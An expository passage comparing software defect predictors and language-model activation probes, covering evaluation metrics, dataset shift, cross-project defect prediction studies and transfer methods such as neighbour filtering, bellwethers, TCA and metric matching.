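# Transferring failure predictors across models, tasks and versions

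## What is a failure predictor, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A failure predictor is a classifier that estimates whether a system will fail on a given case, either before or while the system works on it. Software engineers have built one kind, the defect predictor, for decades. It scores files, modules or individual changes by how likely they are to contain a bug. One of the oldest studies, by Akiyama in 1971, predicted defects in a Fujitsu system from the size of its code, and Shrikanth and Menzies (2021), in *Assessing the Early Bird Heuristic (for Predicting Project Quality)*, note that the approach remains popular.

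The newer kind of failure predictor applies to language models. As a language model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers at each layer, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the model is about to give a wrong answer.

Both kinds of predictor learn from labelled examples of past failures, but a new project or model has few or none. This is why there is interest in transfer, which means using a predictor on a different project, task or model from the one it was trained on. The one that supplied the training data is called the source, and the one where the predictor is used is called the target.

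### One formula, two kinds of features

Take a defect predictor with two features for each file: its length in lines, and the number of times developers changed it in the last three months. Call the pair h. The predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With invented weights of 0.002 per line and 0.3 per change, and b = −4, a file of 1,000 lines with 5 changes scores −0.5, a probability of 0.38. A file of 400 lines with 12 changes scores 0.4, a probability of 0.60. The shorter file is rated riskier because it has changed more often. Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, studied 1.5 million lines of a real telephone switching system and found that the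 number of past changes to a module predicted its later faults better than its length did.

Working predictors mostly just have more features. Shrikanth and Menzies start with 14 features for each change, including the lines added, the file's length before the change, the number of files touched and the developer's experience. They conclude, however, that two measures of size are enough.

Labels are harder to get than features because they come from repair records, which are messy. *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort* drew on AT&T change requests that did not state whether a change repaired a fault. Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell adopted the testers' rule of thumb that a request modifying one or two files was probably a repair, but they checked the rule only on a small sample. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a study from Meta, describes virtually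 all published work as relying on noisy estimates of which change caused a problem. At Meta, experts trace serious incidents to their causes by hand.

A probe uses the same formula, but h holds the model's activations instead of measurements that somebody chose. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives this formula for probes that judge whether a multiple-choice option is correct. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) work with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They take its activations from one middle layer at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt, before the model has generated any of the answer. This gives 2,560 numbers, so the probe has 2,560 weights to learn. To get labels for medical questions, they had the model answer each one, used a second language model to grade the answer against a reference,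 and recorded 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

### Measuring a predictor on ten cases

Suppose a predictor has scored ten cases, of which four turned out to be failures.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Outcome | fail | fail | ok | fail | ok | ok | fail | ok | ok | ok |

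An alarm threshold of 0.5 flags cases 1 to 5. These include three of the four failures, so recall, also called the true-positive rate, is 75%. They also include two of the six successes, so the false-positive rate is 33%. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is three out of five, or 60%. A threshold of 0.82 would flag only cases 1 and 2. It would raise no false alarms, but recall would fall to 50%. A predictor's operating point is its false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use.

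AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random failing case scores above a random non-failing one. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the failing case scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC is unreliable when failures are scarce. One of the question sets that Jafar and colleagues use has 8 wrong answers among 130 test questions. A probe trained on that same set reached an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, but eight failures are too few to read much into that result.

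Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the actual failure rates. The ten scores average 0.50, but only 40% of the cases failed. The top five scores average 0.76 against a failure rate of 60%, and the bottom five average 0.24 against 20%. The average of the two gaps, 0.16 and 0.04, is an expected calibration error of 0.10. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.83, but no score would reach 0.5, so the predictor would never raise an alarm.

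### What the predictors are for

*Retrospective* (Menzies, 2025) gives the standard reason for defect prediction. Budgets for checking software are limited and bugs cluster in certain parts of the code, so even a predictor that is sometimes wrong can help decide where to use expensive methods first. The clustering can be strong. In the AT&T system, the 20% of files that Ostrand and colleagues' model ranked highest contained 71% to 85% of the faults found in testing.

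Companies use the same idea to allocate human review. Meta gives every code change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as high recall when flagging a fixed share of changes, for example flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Meta also uses the score to select low-risk changes for automated review. By default, only the lowest-risk 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the lowest-risk 50% for automated sources with a good record. Changes that went through this system caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. That difference can't be attributed to the score alone, because the system also excludes sensitive code by rule and has a language model inspect the changes.

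A high predicted chance of error can be a reason to withhold a language model's answer or to pass the question to a stronger model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the question alone, and found that when models replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) pass questions to a stronger model based on predicted error, which saves compute.

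A third use is to stop runs that are likely to fail. Agents are language models that work through a task in rounds of acting and receiving feedback, and a run that goes wrong early may use thousands of tokens before it ends. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a separate probe after each of the first six rounds. Each probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the agent's latest action, and it predicts whether the whole run will fail. If the score exceeds a threshold, the run stops. They tested this with three small models in a text-based crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each pair of model and environment. In the best case, Qwen-2.5-7B in the crafting game, the probe had an AUC of 0.86 after one round. Features of the agent's visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, were barely better than chance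 at that point. They became informative only around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had already finished.

Stopping a run that would have succeeded is the harmful error here, so Ruan and colleagues fix the share of successful runs that must survive all six checks. They call this share recall, though for a failure predictor it is one minus the false-positive rate. Controlling each check separately is not enough, because two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. They therefore search for a combination of thresholds that meets the overall target. With 90% of successful runs kept, the method saved 60.2% of generated tokens in its best crafting-game setting and 54.9% in its best shopping setting, but only 24.7% in the weakest of the six pairings. With 95% kept, the two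 best figures drop to 45.0% and 41.5%.

A formal guarantee requires additional data. Even if all n successful test runs survive, the highest survival rate one can certify at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). That is about 97.4% with 114 runs, and certifying 99% takes 299 runs. All of this assumes that future runs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Ruan and colleagues write that when they do not, the probe, the thresholds and the overall control all need refreshing on labelled data.

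### What can change between source and target

Here x stands for the features of a case (the h of the formula) and y for its label, with y = 1 for a failure. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. A predictor learns from cases drawn from the source distribution and is then applied to cases drawn from the target distribution. If the two distributions differ, there is dataset shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends this term after finding that researchers used different names for the same idea and sometimes gave different ideas the same name. It is useful to ask which part of P(x, y) has changed.

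Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, but the probability of failure given those features, P(y|x), does not. For example, the target project may have longer files than the source, while a 2,000-line file is equally risky in both. A predictor that had learned P(y|x) correctly for every file length would still give correct probabilities on the target. In practice, a straight-line fit may be good only over the range of file lengths in the source.

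The failure rate, P(y), can also change. Across the nine medical question sets of Jafar and colleagues, Gemma's share of wrong answers ranges from 6.2% to 71.5%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift when the failure rate changes but the features of failures and successes each keep the same distribution. Recall, false-positive rate and AUC then stay the same, but precision changes. For example, if the ten-case predictor keeps its 75% recall and 33% false-positive rate, 85% of its alarms are right at a failure rate of 71.5%, but only 13% are at 6.2%. Strictly, the definition covers only problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Code metrics and activations come before the failure, so a changed failure rate will more often be a sign that P(x) or P(y|x) has changed.

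Concept drift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer to call "concept shift", is a change in P(y|x), so that the same features now carry a different risk. It can happen without any change in the engineering. Graves and colleagues studied a switching system maintained by two organisations, one domestic and one international. For a problem that produced one fault report in the domestic organisation, the international one filed four on average. Two identical modules, one in each organisation, would therefore have had quite different fault counts, and the model needed an extra parameter to account for the difference. When P(x) and P(y|x) change together, Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded the problem as impossible to solve at the time.

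This assumes that x means the same thing on both sides, which is often untrue because two projects have recorded different code metrics. *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Nam, Fu and colleagues, 2017) notes that most methods for moving predictors between projects require identical metrics. Transfer across mismatched features is called heterogeneous transfer. Language models can be mismatched in a less visible way. Two models may both produce 2,560 numbers, but the 700th number in one need not correspond to the 700th in the other. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes probes as tied to the geometry of one specific checkpoint (one saved state of a model's weights).

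How much a predictor loses in transfer depends on the measure, and Jafar and colleagues use two. The first is the probe's AUC on its source minus its AUC on the target. The second is the AUC of a predictor trained on the target minus the transferred probe's AUC on the target. For example, suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.80 on its source and 0.65 on the target, where a probe trained on the target reaches 0.67. The loss is 0.15 by the first measure but only 0.02 by the second, because failures on the target are hard for any probe to predict. The second measure is the relevant one for deciding whether to reuse a predictor or train a new one.

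### Software and language models side by side

None of the works named so far compares defect predictors to probes, so the correspondence below is an analogy, and some of its rows are sounder than others.

| | Defect predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| System that may fail | software project | language model |
| Later version of it | next release | successor: a fine-tuned checkpoint, or the next model in the line |
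| One case | file, module or change | prompt, or one round of an agent's run |
| One feature | code metric, such as lines added | one coordinate of the activations at a chosen layer and token |
| Number of features | 14 per change in Shrikanth and Menzies | 2,560 per prompt in Jafar and colleagues |
| Usual source of labels | records of later repairs | graded answers, or a known property of the prompt |
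| Transfer between systems | cross-project prediction | probe moved to an unrelated model |
| Transfer over time | cross-version prediction, trained on earlier releases | frozen probe, left unchanged while the model under it changes |

The analogy with software fails when it comes to the experiments each field can run. A researcher can put the same prompts through an old model and a new one. Duan trains probes on two models, updates the models in various ways, and scores the frozen probes on the same held-out prompts before and after each update. He records the change in AUC, along with recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% and the calibration error. Because the prompts are identical, a change in these metrics cannot come from an easier or harder test set. Software has no real equivalent of this paired data, because nobody can pass one file through two projects, and between releases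 a file either stays the same or becomes, in effect, a different case.

Pairing is useful even without labels. Researchers can run the same unlabelled texts, called anchors, through both models to compare their activation spaces or map one onto the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether re-encoding anchors after an update helps, on the reasoning that the new model may still encode a distinction that the old probe no longer detects.

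The analogy also fails for labels. A bug belongs to the code that contains it, but whether a prompt leads to a failure depends on the model that receives it. Some labels do depend only on the input. Duan's four probes detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that are truly unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. These input labels stay correct when the model changes, so the old test set works for every successor. Strictly speaking, a probe with an input label does not predict failure, since a model may handle a harmful request well. Results from such probes are evidence about whether a linear readout of the activations still works after an update. A failure predictor needs that too, but it also needs the model to keep failing on the same inputs.

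A behaviour label depends on what the model does. Lugoloobi and colleagues build their labels by having each model answer each question, up to 50 times for the smaller models, and checking the answers. When each model gave a single deterministic answer to each of their maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 52.5% right and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 80.9%, so the two models' labels must differ on more than a quarter of the problems. Labels can also change while the weights stay the same, as when raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%.

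A frozen probe trained on a behaviour label, such as whether the model answered correctly, can lose accuracy on a successor model because the activations encode the same information differently or because the new model fails on different questions. A native probe, trained on the new model's activations with fresh labels, shows whether the new failures are predictable at all, but not which change made the old probe less accurate. Running both models on the same prompts can separate the two. If the frozen probe, applied to the new model's activations, still predicts which questions the old model got wrong, then it still works on those activations, and its accuracy fell because the failures changed.

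## How well did defect predictors carry over from one software project to another?

In 2009, two research groups published tests of how well a defect predictor from one software project works for another project that has no repair records of its own.

The larger test covered 12 systems of 250,000 to 4.6 million lines of code each, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, SQL Server 2005 and Eclipse. For *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann and four colleagues made 28 data sets from different versions of these systems, at the level of either files or larger components. They trained a predictor on one data set and tested it on another for all 622 pairings that made sense, which excluded, for example, predicting an old release of Eclipse from a newer one. The features were ratios, such as lines added divided by total lines, which put large and small projects on a comparable scale.

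A pair counted as a success if its precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) were all above 0.75. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

That figure probably overstates the loss from transfer, because predictors trained and tested on the same project often fall short of the same threshold. Zimmermann lists six such predictors from an earlier Microsoft study, and only two had both precision and recall above 0.75. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski replicated 24 methods designed for transfer in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, and the predictions also seldom reached 0.75 on all three measures.

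Prediction between the two browsers worked well in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88 on Internet Explorer. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so it missed 96% of the defective components. Zimmermann left the cause open and asked whether different metrics would change the result. The alarm threshold may have been part of the problem. Given its precision and recall, the predictor must have raised only about seven alarms for every hundred defective components. This could happen if its scores were all low on Firefox, even if it ranked the components reasonably well.

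### More defects found, and many more false alarms

Measuring how much worse a predictor performs after transfer requires a local predictor tested on the same cases. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues made this comparison in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, which came out a few months before Zimmermann's paper. The idea came from a Turkish software company that wanted fewer bugs in 2007 but had no historical data, so the researchers gave it a predictor trained on NASA projects. The company looked at the code that the predictor flagged, found bugs there, and asked for more studies.

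The researchers used seven NASA projects, which they treated as seven companies because different teams had developed them at different sites. From each project they set aside a random 10% of the modules (here, single functions) as a test set. They trained one predictor on the remaining 90% of the same project and another on the other six projects. Both used the same 19 code metrics and a simple algorithm, naive Bayes, which treats each metric as independent evidence. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits.

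Using outside data instead of local data raised median recall from 75% to 97% and the median false-positive rate from 29% to 64%. Both rates rose in six of the seven projects, and neither changed significantly in the seventh.

PC1, flight software for a satellite, has 1,109 modules, for example, of which about 77 are defective. If the median rates for PC1 held across the whole project, the local predictor would find 49 of the defective modules and raise 279 false alarms. The outside predictor would find all 77 but raise 960 false alarms, so engineers would have to inspect 94% of the modules. Turhan and colleagues showed their overall results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept a false-positive rate of 64%. The researchers allowed for exceptions, such as safety-critical software, where missing a defect has very serious consequences, and cases where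 checking an alarm takes almost no effort.

They attributed the result to the variety of the outside data. Six projects contain more kinds of defect than one, which helps recall, but also more modules of extreme size or complexity that are largely irrelevant to the target. In support of this, false alarms fell sharply when they trained only on outside modules that resembled the target's, though recall also fell somewhat.

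These figures also can't rule out that some of the difference between local and outside data may come from where the threshold fell rather than from how well each predictor ranked the modules. Lowering any predictor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. A single predictor could have a recall of 75% with 29% false positives at one threshold, and a recall of 97% with 64% false positives at a lower one.

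The same pattern appeared in the software of a Turkish maker of domestic appliances. Predictors trained on the NASA projects had a median recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 65%, compared with 88% and 29% for local predictors. Here, the local predictor for each product was trained on the company's two other products, so it was also transferred between projects, though within one company. This worked well for two of the three products, but in the third the local predictor caught only 40% of the defective modules.

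Turhan and colleagues also asked how much local data a company needs before it can stop using data from other companies. In five of the seven NASA projects, no larger training set did significantly better than one of 100 modules. The other two projects needed 200 and 300 modules. They estimated that building and testing 100 modules takes 2.4 to 3.7 person-months. But they drew their 100 modules at random from finished projects, and the first 100 modules of a new project may be less representative.

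### Counting lines instead of alarms

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012), in *Recalling the "imprecision" of cross-project defect prediction*, replied that the usual measures were wrong for judging transfer. Herbold (2017), in *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction*, summarises their experiment on 38 versions of nine projects. Predictors trained on other projects did worse than those trained on the same project on AUC and on the F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). However, the researchers found no significant difference when they measured defects found relative to lines of code inspected.

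The measure was the area under the cost-effectiveness curve (AUCEC). The curve plots the share of bugs found against the share of code inspected, starting with the files that the predictor ranks highest. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) uses random inspection as the baseline, where inspecting x% of the code finds x% of the bugs on average. The paper also recommends using only the first part of the curve, since inspecting all the code of a large system is very expensive.

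A hypothetical example shows how the conclusion can change. A project has 10,000 lines of code and ten bugs, each in a different file, and the team has time to read 2,000 lines.

| | Local predictor | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Files read within the budget | 5 | 10 |
| Average length of those files | 400 lines | 200 lines |
| Files that contain a bug | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |
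| F-measure | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Bugs found per 1,000 lines read | 2 | 2 |

The outside predictor has half the precision of the local one. Its AUC will probably also be lower, because it ranks six clean files near the top, while the local predictor ranks one there. But the team finds four bugs with either predictor, twice as many as it would by reading 2,000 lines at random. If the team finds the bugs at an even pace, the AUCEC over this budget is ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 for both predictors, compared with 0.02 for random reading.

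This depends on the false alarms being short files. If the outside predictor's ten files averaged 400 lines, the team would get through only five of them and would expect to find two bugs, no better than chance. It also depends on reading taking up most of the effort. If someone has to find each file's owner and learn what the code is for, ten alarms take more work than five, however short the files are. Rahman and colleagues' result therefore applies to teams that inspect code line by line and have a fixed limit on how much they can read. Finding no significant difference between the two kinds of predictor also does not establish that they are equally good.

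A budget in lines leaves out the cost of missed defects. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, cites estimates that a defect found after release costs 15 to 50 times as much as the additional checking. One of his measures counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed defect as some number in that range. For the PC1 figures above, counting a missed defect as 15 gives the local predictor a cost of 279 + 28 × 15 = 699 and the outside one a cost of 960. Counting it as 50 raises the local predictor's cost to 1,679, while the outside one's stays at 960 because it misses no defects. The outside predictor costs less when a missed defect counts as more than about 24 false alarms.

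However, flagging every module in PC1, which requires no predictor, would cost 1,032, so the outside predictor reduces the cost by only 7%. Such results are common. Herbold tested 26 cross-project methods on two data collections, and almost none significantly outperformed treating all code as defective.

### What the pooled studies show

By 2015 there were enough studies to combine. In *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017) found 46 studies and kept the 30 that passed their quality checks and supplied usable data. They then pooled those that compared outside predictors with local ones. They excluded the 622-pair experiment because it failed their check on how studies report performance.

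The table gives their main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each effect is the difference between outside and local predictors, divided by the standard deviation of the results, and a negative number means local predictors did better. The researchers grouped the results by study, by the data set under test and by learning algorithm, and the table shows the first two groupings.

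| Measure | Studies | Effect, grouped by study | Effect, grouped by data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 7 | −0.56 (−0.77 to −0.36) | −1.13 (−1.54 to −0.71) |
| Recall | 11 | 0.27 (−0.35 to 0.88) | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.46) |
| F-measure | 8 | −0.01 (−1.07 to 1.06) | −0.69 (−0.98 to −0.41) |
| AUC | 4 | −0.58 (−1.20 to 0.03) | −0.87 (−1.34 to −0.40) |

Lower precision with outside data is the most secure finding, since it holds under both groupings and the studies agree with one another. Recall may be slightly higher, which fits what Turhan and colleagues saw, but the evidence is weaker. A fall in AUC means that the ranking itself has become worse, so a better threshold would not fully repair the predictor. The AUC estimate comes from only four studies, however, and just misses significance when results are grouped by study.

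The comparison is also biased towards outside predictors. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the outside results include the best transfer methods researchers had devised, while the local predictors were usually simple benchmarks. Local predictors built with equal care would probably widen the gap. None of the four measures accounts for the number of lines inspected, so the pooled results neither support nor contradict Rahman and colleagues.

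### Which projects predict each other?

It would help to know in advance which pairs of projects a predictor will transfer between. Zimmermann and his colleagues compared the two projects in each pair on traits such as domain, company, programming language and size. They then ran 375 statistical tests to see whether each trait affected precision, recall or accuracy, and corrected for the number of tests.

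The results give little support to simply borrowing a predictor from a similar project. Sharing a domain, as two browsers do, raised accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall. Sharing a programming language raised accuracy but lowered recall. Precision was lower when the projects came from different companies or when the target had more cases than the source. When both projects used code reviews, precision and recall rose but accuracy fell.

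When a trait affected both recall and accuracy, it almost always moved them in opposite directions, as one would expect if the traits mainly changed how many components the predictor flagged. Where most components are clean, flagging more of them catches more defects but also produces more mistakes overall. The tests may therefore be better evidence of which pairs lead to many flagged components than of which projects share the same causes of failure. The 622 pairs also come from only 12 systems, including six versions of Tomcat, so they are far from independent, and the tests probably make the effects look more certain than they are.

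The team also looked for combinations of traits that led to good predictions. The best combination for recall reached 0.728, short of the 0.75 required for success. One of its conditions was that the target had relatively more pre-release bugs than the source. The best combination for accuracy reached 0.843, but it required the two projects to be equal in that respect, so no source could meet both conditions.

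Later researchers had more success with measurements of the data than with labels such as "browser". According to Hosseini and colleagues, He and colleagues used about 160,000 predictions to learn how to match source projects to target projects by the statistical distributions of their metrics. Data from a well-chosen source sometimes gave better predictions than the target project's own data. Still, a general predictor that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,385 open-source projects improved when they added background facts such as the programming language, the number of developers and whether the project used an issue tracker.

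### Weak points in the data

Much of this evidence comes from a few data collections. Hosseini and colleagues found NASA's projects in 54% of the studies they analysed, and a collection by Jureczko and Madeyski in 65%. The Jureczko and Madeyski collection includes 17 projects that students wrote within a year. Three of those have fewer than five defective classes, and Herbold left these three out of his benchmark as too small to analyse.

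The two public copies of the NASA data differ in their numbers of features and modules, so two papers that name the same NASA project may have used different data. Test sets are also small. CM1, the software for a spacecraft instrument, has about 49 defective modules. Each 10% test set in Turhan and colleagues' experiment contained about five defective ones, so a single module could change recall by 20 percentage points.

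Errors in the labels are a further problem. If a defect never made it into the repair records, the module that contains it is labelled clean, and correctly flagging that module counts as a false alarm. Only two of the studies that Hosseini and colleagues analysed tried to deal with noise in the data. Some collections, including the one from the Turkish appliance maker, have labels that were checked by hand, but these collections are small.

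Differences between studies make it hard to correct for any of this afterwards. Herbold set out to compare the performance of methods across 50 publications but gave up because their data, algorithms and measures differed too much. The choice of data also seems to affect how well predictors appear to transfer. Hosseini and colleagues found that much of the evidence in favour of outside predictors came from the NASA and Jureczko collections. Measured by AUC, outside predictors did better than local ones on only three data sets, all from NASA.

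## Which transfer methods helped in software, and did they beat simple rules?

Between 2008 and 2016, researchers published more than two dozen methods for making defect predictors work better on other projects. Most assume that the target project has code but no repair records. They can therefore correct for covariate shift but can't detect concept drift, such as when long files are risky in the source project but safe in the target.

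### Choosing what to learn from

To reduce the false alarms they had found, Turhan and colleagues discarded the outside modules least similar to the target's. For each target module, they selected the ten outside modules with the most similar metrics. They then pooled these selections, removed duplicates, and trained the predictor on the pool.

Here is a small invented case that keeps two neighbours instead of ten. Target module X has 100 lines and 10 branches, and target module Y has 50 lines and 4 branches. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance that He, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Simplification of Training Data for Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, give for this kind of filter, but applied to logarithms, since otherwise the number of lines would swamp the number of branches:

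d = √[(log₁₀ lines₁ − log₁₀ lines₂)² + (log₁₀ branches₁ − log₁₀ branches₂)²]

| Source module | Lines | Branches | Defective | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 8 | no | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| B | 90 | 14 | yes | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 40 | 5 | no | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| D | 60 | 3 | no | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| E | 1,000 | 100 | yes | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| F | 2,000 | 150 | yes | 1.75 | 2.25 |

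X keeps A and B, and Y keeps C and D. The predictor trains on these four modules, not on E and F, which are far larger than anything in the target. But the filter doesn't use the defect labels, and in this case it removed two of the three defective modules.

He and colleagues added a coarser step before the filter. They summarise each release by the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of its metrics, keep the releases closest to the target, and then look for similar files. With naive Bayes, this worked better than the existing filters on 34 releases of ten open-source projects. However, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*, mention a study by Bin and colleagues that compared more ways of selecting modules and found selection unnecessary.

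A simpler approach is to find the one project in a group whose data gives the best predictions on the others. Krishna and Menzies (2017), in *Bellwethers*, call this project the bellwether. They find it by training a predictor on each project in turn and testing it on all the others. A new project then uses the bellwether's predictor. They report that this gave predictions comparable to those of more elaborate methods, including TCA+, described below.

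The search for a bellwether needs labels for every project, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of projects. With 756 projects, there are 756 × 755 = 570,780 tests to run. *How to GENERALize Across Many Software Projects* (Majumder, Krishna and Xia, 2019) reduces this number by clustering similar projects, finding a bellwether in each cluster, and comparing only those bellwethers in later rounds. With N projects in m equal clusters, the first round takes about N²/m comparisons instead of N². This search was 29 times faster and produced a single predictor for all 756 projects, which did as well as or better than earlier methods. The predictor's features included records of who changed the code and how, which many older datasets lack.

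### Changing the features

One can rescale the metrics instead of discarding source modules. In 2009, Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu took logarithms and used the median to put the source and target projects on the same scale. If the median file has 400 lines in the source and 100 in the target, an 800-line source file is treated like a 200-line target file, because both are twice their project's median.

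Transfer component analysis (TCA), which Nam, Pan and Kim brought to defect prediction in 2013, builds new features on which the two projects look alike. If φ(x) stands for the new features of a module x, the method tries to make this quantity small:

D = ‖ average of φ(x) over source modules − average of φ(x) over target modules ‖²

The method also has to preserve variation between modules, because making them all identical would bring D to zero. The predictor then trains on the source modules' new features and uses the same features to score the target modules.

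For example, suppose the average source module scores 2.5 for the logarithm of its lines and 1.5 for the logarithm of its branches, while the target averages 2.0 and 1.0. On these two features, D is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Replacing both with their difference gives a feature that averages 1.0 in both projects, so D is zero. But this feature measures lines per branch and contains no direct information about size. If size predicted bugs, the transformation has removed the useful information. TCA usually keeps several new features and can use nonlinear as well as linear combinations of metrics, but it chooses them without using defect data, so it can still discard information that predicts bugs.

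TCA is sensitive to how the metrics are scaled beforehand. TCA+, the version Nam, Pan and Kim recommended, picks a scaling automatically. It measures the distances between modules within each project, then compares the two projects on their number of modules and on the mean, median, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of those distances. It then uses simple rules to choose whether to leave the metrics alone, rescale them to between 0 and 1, or standardise them in one of several ways.

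The method also needs a lot of computation, because it has to solve an eigenvalue problem on a table with a row and a column for every module. Herbold tried to run it on 17,681 modules, which gives a table with over 300 million entries. It had not finished after 48 hours on a cluster with up to 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory per machine.

Zhang and colleagues used ranks to build their "universal" predictor. They grouped projects with similar backgrounds and metric distributions, then replaced each metric value with a level from 1 to 10 based on where it fell within its group. A 300-line file might get a 10 in a group where files are short and a 5 in a group where 300 lines is typical. One predictor can then learn from all the groups at once. However, ranking removes differences in absolute size between groups, so the predictor cannot use the ranks to learn that one group has more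 bugs because its files are longer.

### Matching metrics with different names

All of these methods need shared metrics, but datasets often have hardly any in common. The AEEEM collection of five Java projects has 61 metrics per class and shares only one with the NASA data, the number of lines of code.

Nam and colleagues match metrics by the shape of their distributions rather than by name. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the method first keeps the 15% of source metrics that best separate defective modules from clean ones. It then compares each of these with every target metric using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 70% of source modules are below 10 on one metric and 40% of target modules are below 10 on another, the gap at 10 is 0.3. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value. The method uses this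 as a similarity score and drops pairs that score 0.05 or less.

The last step pairs source metrics with target metrics to maximize the total score, using no metric twice. Suppose source metric S1 scores 0.60 with target metric T1 and 0.50 with T2, while S2 scores 0.55 with T1 and 0.06 with T2. The method pairs S1 with T2 and S2 with T1, for a total of 1.05. Taking the best pair first would match S1 with T1 and leave S2 with T2, for a total of 0.66. A logistic regression trained on the source metrics then takes each matched target metric as input in place of its source metric.

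Two metrics can have the same distribution but measure unrelated things, so the method depends on metrics with similar distributions also having a similar relationship to bugs. The same concern applies to maps between the activation spaces of two language models.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the method found at least one match in only 623 of 962 pairs of projects. Part of the reason may be that, with many modules, even a slight difference between two distributions gives a p-value below 0.05. Their results fit this explanation. When the target was one of the Turkish appliance maker's projects, which have 36 to 121 modules each, 94% of pairs had a match. When the target was one of the NASA projects, some of which have thousands of modules, 53% did.

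### Rules that need no source at all

A transfer method is useful only if it does better than methods that ignore the source data. Several simple rules ignore it and rank a project's modules using only the project's own code.

The simplest rule ranks modules by size. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested two versions of it in *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey*. ManualDown ranks the largest modules first, because longer modules tend to have more bugs. ManualUp ranks the smallest first, because small modules tend to have more bugs per line, which matters to a team that can only read a fixed number of lines. Which ranking to use therefore depends on the purpose.

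Other rules use all the metrics. Nam and Kim's CLA counts how many of a module's metrics are above the project's median and labels the modules with high counts as defective. Their CLAMI then removes metrics and modules that conflict with these labels and trains a classifier on the rest. Zhang and colleagues link similar modules in a network, split the network in two with spectral clustering, and label the half with the higher average metrics as defective. All of these rules rely on defective modules having higher metric values than clean ones.

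### What the benchmark found, and its correction

Before 2017 it was hard to say which methods worked best, because researchers rarely tested each other's. In Herbold's survey of the field, only ten of the proposed methods had been reused in another publication. The most popular, Turhan's filter, was used for comparison nine times.

Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski ran 24 methods on five data collections. They ranked them by AUC, F-measure, G-measure (which combines recall with the share of clean modules not flagged as defective) and a correlation between predicted and actual labels. As a baseline, they trained ordinary classifiers on all the outside data without any transfer method.

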